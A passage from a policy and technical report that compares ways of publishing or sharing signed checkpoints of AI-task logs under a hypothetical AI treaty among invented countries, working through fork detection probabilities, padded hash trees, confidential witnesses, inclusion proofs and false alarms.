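Even where the bargain works, the parties can reassure each other without publishing anything. Publication would extend that reassurance to outsiders, who are least able to judge whether it is justified. A state could keep its public count steady while running forbidden research at an unlogged site, or add thousands of trivial tasks to make its programme look stronger. Outsiders would see only the total, while the parties might discover either trick through chip inventories and inspections.

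Access matters most when the count rises suddenly. If the hypothetical site's count jumps to a million because its agents have started splitting jobs into five tasks, a party can ask for an explanation and inspect some of the records. A government outside the treaty would see the same jump but have no right to ask about it. Its analysts might reasonably conclude that a major project had begun and advise it to start one too.

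## One hypothetical treaty under five visibility arrangements

Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, sign a treaty that bans certain kinds of automated AI experiment and permits the rest. Every research site logs one entry for each task an AI agent finishes, and the site signs a checkpoint once a day. Foreign inspectors can ask for inclusion proofs and read selected records on site. Arden's main site finishes about 400,000 tasks a day. Three more countries, Corvia, Delmark and Estria, join later. The example follows only Arden's log because the same reasoning applies to the other countries' sites. The probabilities are invented and serve only to compare the arrangements.

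### Two parties, one foreign reader

While the treaty has two members, Belmar is the only foreign reader of Arden's log, so Arden cannot show different versions to different foreign governments. It could still try to change past entries. Suppose Arden logs a run on Monday, learns on Wednesday that Belmar considers such runs forbidden, and changes Monday's entry. Belmar has kept Monday's checkpoint and asks for a consistency proof from Monday to Wednesday, which Arden cannot produce.

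*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) points out that this check compares a log only with what the same reader saw earlier, so it can't show what other readers see. That limit hardly matters when there is only one foreign reader.

Publication would help Belmar a little if it lost its old checkpoints. IETF's *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft design for directories of messaging keys, warns that users who lose their stored data become less able to detect a fork. A government can easily back up a file of about a hundred bytes. Arden's spies might alter those backups, but they could not alter every copy that strangers had downloaded.

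The main benefit of publication is that Belmar could no longer hide its discovery of the rewritten entry, which it might do if, for example, it had violations of its own. Outsiders who had saved Monday's checkpoint could expose the change, but only if Arden published the altered log. Arden could leave the old version on its website and send the new one only to Belmar. To prevent this, the treaty could make the published checkpoint the official one and require the parties to reject any other.

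Even that rule fails if the two governments collude. They could exchange accurate logs in private and publish a false one, and nobody else would know unless somebody leaked a private checkpoint.

### Five parties, four foreign readers

When the treaty has five members, Arden has a reason to fork its log. Inspectors from Belmar, Corvia and Delmark have seen the record of a run that they consider harmless but Estria would call a violation. Arden shows those three countries a log that includes the record and Estria a log with an innocent entry in its place, and each country's own checks succeed.

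The fork comes to light only if Estria compares checkpoints with one of the other three. Suppose each of these three pairs has an independent 0.3 chance of comparing within a month. The chance that none of them does is 0.7³, or 0.343, so the chance of detection is about 0.66. Arden would do worse with any other division of its readers:

| How Arden divides the four readers | Pairs that would expose the fork | Chance of detection in a month |
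|---|---|---|
| Three see one version, one sees another | 3 | 0.66 |
| Two see one version, two see another | 4 | 0.76 |
| Two share a version, the others each see their own | 5 | 0.83 |
| All four see different versions | 6 | 0.88 |

Arden can't undo the fork later, because each reader will demand consistency with what it has already accepted. If each of the three pairs gets a fresh 0.3 chance every month, the probability of detection rises to 0.88 after two months and 0.96 after three. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) similarly finds that, in computer networks in general, honest participants will eventually obtain proof of a fork if nobody can keep them apart forever, but that nobody can promise when without further assumptions.

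If Belmar, Corvia and Delmark belong to an alliance that refuses to share intelligence with Estria, their decisions about whether to compare checkpoints with it are not independent. In the extreme case, either all three compare or none does, and the chance that they do is only 0.3. Further months would raise that chance little while the dispute lasted, and such disputes can last a long time.

Suppose Arden must also publish its checkpoints, and each country checks the public copy within the month with probability 0.9. Arden's best choice is to publish the version that the other three countries have, so that only Estria can discover the fork from the public copy. Estria then detects it with probability 0.9, without any other government's help. If the private comparisons continue as well, the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.343 × 0.1, or about 0.97. If Arden published Estria's version instead,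 each of the other three could discover the fork, and the chance that all of them failed to check would be only 0.001.

A website can also show different visitors different things, so Arden might recognise Estria's computers and send them the false version. *Key Transparency* (McMillion, 2023), an early draft for messaging directories, describes a defence in which a user requests a checkpoint normally and then again through an anonymous channel. If the two signed checkpoints conflict, they prove the fork. This works for a public log because anyone can request a checkpoint anonymously. Under a parties-only rule, readers have to identify themselves, so they must rely on exchanging checkpoints with one another.

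The treaty could make that exchange compulsory, with each party sending every checkpoint it received to all the others on the same day. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, a checkpoint takes up 112 bytes, so this would take very little bandwidth. If Estria received at least one genuine copy from the others with probability 0.9, compulsory exchange would work as well as publication without showing outsiders anything. If every party complied, the exchange would catch every fork of this kind. Requiring signatures from a suitable quorum of witnesses would prevent the fork.

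So the large difference between 0.66 and 0.9 is an argument against voluntary comparison, and only secondarily an argument for publication. Publication is still more robust in one respect, because Estria can use the published checkpoints even when the other governments ignore their duty to share.

### The arrangements side by side

The table assumes that delayed release happens after three months. It splits the parties-only arrangement in two because the results depend heavily on whether the parties must compare checkpoints. In the two-party case, Belmar can detect rewritten history under every arrangement, so the second column shows what happens if it doesn't report it.

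| Arrangement | Two parties: Belmar stays silent | Five parties: chance of catching the fork in a month | What outsiders learn | When outsiders can check | Who can raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Outsiders can expose the change | 0.90–0.97 | All records | At once | Anyone |
| Public checkpoints, private entries | Outsiders can expose the change | 0.90–0.97 | Log size and timing | At once | Anyone for forks; parties for bad entries |
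| Delayed checkpoints | Outsiders can expose it three months later | 0.66; at least 0.90 after release | Old log sizes and timing | After three months | Parties first, then anyone |
| Outside witnesses under confidentiality | Witnesses know but may have to keep quiet | Close to 1 if all readers require the same honest witness | Nothing | Never | Parties; witnesses if the treaty allows |
| Parties only, voluntary comparison | Outsiders never learn | 0.66 | Nothing | Never | Parties |
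| Parties only, compulsory comparison | Outsiders never learn | Close to 1 if the parties comply | Nothing | Never | Parties |

If Arden released bare totals instead of delayed checkpoints, the 0.66 would never improve.

### Cheating that leaves a consistent log

Every probability in the table is zero if Arden never logs the run, or if it logs the run under a false description that it shows to everyone.

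This limits the value of catching forks, because a state with a secret site has no need to fork its log.

Treitz used automated proofs to test whether Certificate Transparency can identify everyone responsible for a false certificate without blaming anyone innocent. In its basic form, it can do this only if the logs are honest. Letting readers exchange checkpoints did not remove the need for honest logs, but checking the logs' signed promises against their contents did. This supports requiring inspectors to compare checkpoints and also to demand inclusion proofs for jobs they learn of from outside the log.

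Detecting a job that leaves no outside evidence requires other methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes interviews with AI staff and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other country's cooperation. These methods work equally well whether Arden's checkpoints are public or secret.

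### One public value a day

Arden could let outsiders check for forks without revealing how many tasks it runs. The idea goes back at least to a mailing-list discussion of messaging directories. Perrin (2015), in *Another Take At Public Key Distribution*, suggested rebuilding the directory's tree in each epoch and padding it with dummy users to a large constant size, such as a billion. He thought this could hide the number of users and the rate of change if the server also limited queries, but said he had not worked out the numbers.

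For Arden's site, the numbers are manageable. A tree with 21 levels of hashing above its leaves has 2,097,152 slots, about five times as many as the site needs on a normal day. The design would work as follows:

1. As each task finishes, the log puts its record into a random free slot, hashed together with a secret random number.
2. At midnight, the log fills every other slot with a dummy, which is the hash of the word "empty" and a different secret number.
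3. At 1 a.m., whatever the day's volume, Arden signs and publishes the date, the root hash and the hash of the previous day's statement.
4. The parties receive the same statement, plus all the leaf hashes, which take up about 67 megabytes. They recompute the root and compare it with the published one.
5. Inspectors choose slots to open. For a real task, Arden shows them the record on site. For a dummy, it reveals the secret number, and they check that the hash matches the word "empty".

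The toy tree from the start of the report shows why outsiders cannot count the tasks. Its eight leaves gave a root of 51. If A to C were real tasks and D to H were dummies, the public would still see only the number 51, which would look no different from the root for eight real tasks. Every inclusion proof would contain three hashes. At Arden's site, every proof would contain 21 hashes.

Linking each statement to the previous one replaces the usual consistency proof. If Arden shows Estria a different value for one day, every later statement it sends Estria must continue from that value, so the two chains can never merge.

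Outsiders learn that the site exists and that it finishes at most 2,097,152 tasks a day. Lecture slides from a Stanford course describe messaging directories with the same limit on what users can learn, because dummy entries let them see only an upper bound on the number of real ones. Outsiders could also notice missed deadlines, although Arden could avoid most of them by calculating the root on a backup system elsewhere.

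On an unusually busy day, the tree could fill up. McMillion writes that no hash-based directory can completely hide how often it changes, and operators can only pad the rate up to a fixed ceiling. Arden would have to carry extra entries over to the next day or use a larger tree, which would reveal that activity had grown. If the treaty capped the number of tasks, the ceiling could equal the cap, so exceeding it would be a violation.

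#### What the parties can still infer

The parties can still estimate research tempo under this design. If Belmar's inspectors open 1,000 random slots on a normal day, they will find about 191 real tasks and can estimate the day's total with a standard error of about 26,000 tasks, or 6.5%. In the IETF's design, an outside auditor sees the number and timing of changes but cannot distinguish real ones from padding. The padding works there because the auditor never opens an entry, which a treaty inspector has to do.

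#### Delay and dummy entries

Arden isn't committed to a day's log entries until it publishes that day's value. It could log a forbidden run at 9 a.m. and replace it with a dummy entry at noon. The parties could catch this swap by taking private checkpoints every hour. Outsiders would still receive one value a day, so they might have to wait up to a day for a value to compare.

The dummies cause more trouble, because Arden could log a forbidden run, show it to an ally, and tell everyone else that the slot was a dummy. In McMillion's draft, a fake entry is a set of random values that nobody asks the server to explain. Requiring Arden to open dummies on request prevents the deception, because Arden cannot find a second input that produces the same hash. But inspectors who open 1,000 random slots have only about a 0.05% chance of picking one particular slot, and they would have to open about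 5,200 to see 1,000 real records. Arden could save them time by marking the real entries in the parties' copy, and they could then test a sample of the supposed dummies separately.

Arden might prefer to give all empty slots the same default value, as in the trees that Meiklejohn and colleagues use to store large directories. This would let it store and send far less data, and the root alone would still hide the count. But inclusion proofs would contain the recognisable hash of an empty slot, so anyone who saw a few of them could estimate how full the tree was. Random dummies are worth the extra data if outsiders will ever see proofs.

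### Padding, noise, delay and confidential witnesses

Arden could also keep an ordinary log and add dummy entries until it grew by 1,200,000 entries every day. With 400,000 real tasks a day, the log would be three times as large. If the site finished 1,000,000 tasks in a day, the number of dummies would fall from 800,000 to 200,000 and outsiders would see no change. For hourly checkpoints, the log would have to grow by exactly 50,000 entries an hour, and a surge after a power failure might exceed that limit.

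The hashes would take up about 14 gigabytes a year instead of 4.7, which is still little storage for a data centre. However, the June revision of the IETF's architecture draft warns that dummies may make up a substantial part of a log, and that operators need to delete old data to keep its size manageable. For the treaty, the larger burden is again on inspectors' time, because only one in three randomly chosen entries would be real. In return, Arden's log would commit to entries throughout the day and could use existing witness software.

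Adding random noise to the count works well for hiding individual records, but Arden wants to hide the total. *DP-Sync* (2021) adds such noise for databases that store private records with an outside company. It uses dummy records and differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's record hardly changes what an observer sees. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called epsilon, with smaller values giving more privacy. At an epsilon of 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 records is enough to hide one record in a count, but it would do nothing to hide a rise of 600,000 tasks. Hiding that rise to the same standard would take noise with a standard deviation of about 850,000, which is more than the 800,000 dummies that constant padding needs on a normal day.

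Delayed release needs no dummies, but outsiders eventually get the site's full history of daily counts, which may help them predict its future behaviour. Its benefit depends on relations between the parties. If all three pairs got a fresh chance to compare every month, they would have a 0.96 chance of finding the fork before the three months were up, and publication would add little. But if an alliance had refused to talk to Estria throughout, the release might be Estria's first chance to find the fork.

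Confidential witnesses can act much sooner by refusing to sign a conflicting checkpoint. But they see the log's size unless Arden pads it, and a duty of secrecy may stop them from warning anyone except the parties. Scher and colleagues describe confidentiality obligations with criminal penalties for staff who leak information. A treaty could make one exception to let witnesses publish two conflicting signed values. If those were daily values from a padded tree, the witnesses would expose the fork without revealing how much research Arden was doing.

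Publishing one padded value a day is probably the best compromise of these. Amodo, a company building a pilot system for re-running AI computations, takes a similar approach to verification in general. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, it calls for the parties to agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while everything else stays private. With a daily value, the claim would be that Arden has shown everyone the same log.

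### When outsiders should receive inclusion proofs

A public service that supplied inclusion proofs on request would help spies test guesses and could endanger the people it was meant to help. A journalist who asked Arden for a proof would tell Arden which record had leaked, and perhaps who had leaked it.

Arden could instead attach the proof and the secret number to each record as soon as it published the day's value. The proof adds only 672 bytes. An engineer who leaked the record could leak the proof with it, and the journalist could check both against the public value without contacting Arden. If they matched, Arden could no longer dismiss the record as a forgery. If the engineer had no proof, the journalist could not tell whether the run was unlogged or the engineer had failed to copy the proof.

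This is a strong reason to publish daily values even if no outsider looks for forks. But Arden would have good reason to resist, because the same proof would let a foreign spy show a buyer that stolen records were genuine. Arden might respond by giving fewer employees access to the records.

The treaty could require public proofs in a few situations and otherwise let only the parties see them. If Arden publicly cites a record to show its innocence, it should have to publish the proof too, as should a party that accuses Arden on the basis of a logged record. In both cases the record is already public, so the proof reveals little more. Random slots and secret numbers would prevent the proof from exposing neighbouring entries.

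### Who the authorised readers would be

Past treaties give some idea of who would receive the private copies. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examines Uppsala University data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

| | Treaties between two states | Treaties among more than two |
|---|---|---|
| States inspect each other | 95% | Not given |
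| Inspectors from an institution | 4.9% | 47.4% |

In the two-party treaty, Arden's authorised reader would therefore almost certainly be part of Belmar's government. That reader would have strong reasons to look for cheating, but also political reasons to keep quiet about what it found.

The five-party case is less predictable, because institutions do slightly less than half of the inspecting even in larger treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference partly by the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections. That reason is weaker here, because five countries all inspecting one another would have 20 inspecting relationships, compared with 9,900 for a hundred countries. Their other reason, that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political, still applies. They also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight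 to nine times as often as national ones, and a daily feed of log data would fit that practice well.

The figures come from a two-day research sprint and show only an association. None of them measures how well the inspectors performed.

If an international agency were the only reader and the parties relied on its reports, Arden would again have just one foreign audience, so it could not fork the log. The agency's own checks would catch rewritten history, and the remaining danger would be that its leaders would stay silent. If the parties also received checkpoints directly, forks would become possible again, but the agency could collect and compare all the copies. Scher and colleagues' draft would have the treaty's technical body pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This would help those two governments find a fork but would leave the other parties dependent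 on them.

### False alarms and political silence

Most alarms would probably concern late or missing values. If the five parties had 50 sites between them, each publishing one value a day, they would publish 18,250 values a year. If ordinary faults delayed one in a thousand, about 18 would be late each year. If a state deliberately withheld a value once every ten years, only about one late value in 180 would be deliberate, so newspapers that treated every missed deadline as evidence of cheating would nearly always be wrong.

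Conflicting signatures are much better evidence than reports of missing values. When an alert comes without them, for example because a log did not respond, *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) recommends that participants try to confirm it independently. The treaty could follow the same rule by letting anyone publish conflicting signatures but sending reports of missing values to the parties first.

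Even two signatures don't prove intent. A server that crashed and restarted from an old backup might sign a second value for the same day, or a thief might have stolen the signing key. Arden should have a chance to explain before a rival government responds.

The longer that chance lasts, the more time governments have to keep the matter secret. Suppose all four foreign readers learn of the fork, and each has an independent 0.4 chance of announcing it. The chance that at least one announces it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.87. In the two-party treaty, where only Belmar knows, it is 0.4. The figure for four readers is probably too optimistic, because the same pressure could silence all of them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states have historically not demanded special inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. They therefore recommend automatic triggers that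 don't depend on any state's willingness to accuse another.

Conflicting checkpoints could trigger automatic publication after a week. The parties or the agency would have that week to find an innocent cause, and would then have to publish both signed values along with Arden's explanation. No government could veto the release. A week is short enough to make suppression difficult and should be long enough to identify a restored backup, though perhaps not to trace a stolen key. The rule would still depend on somebody reporting the conflict. If all the readers kept quiet, an outsider could find the conflict only if there were a public copy.
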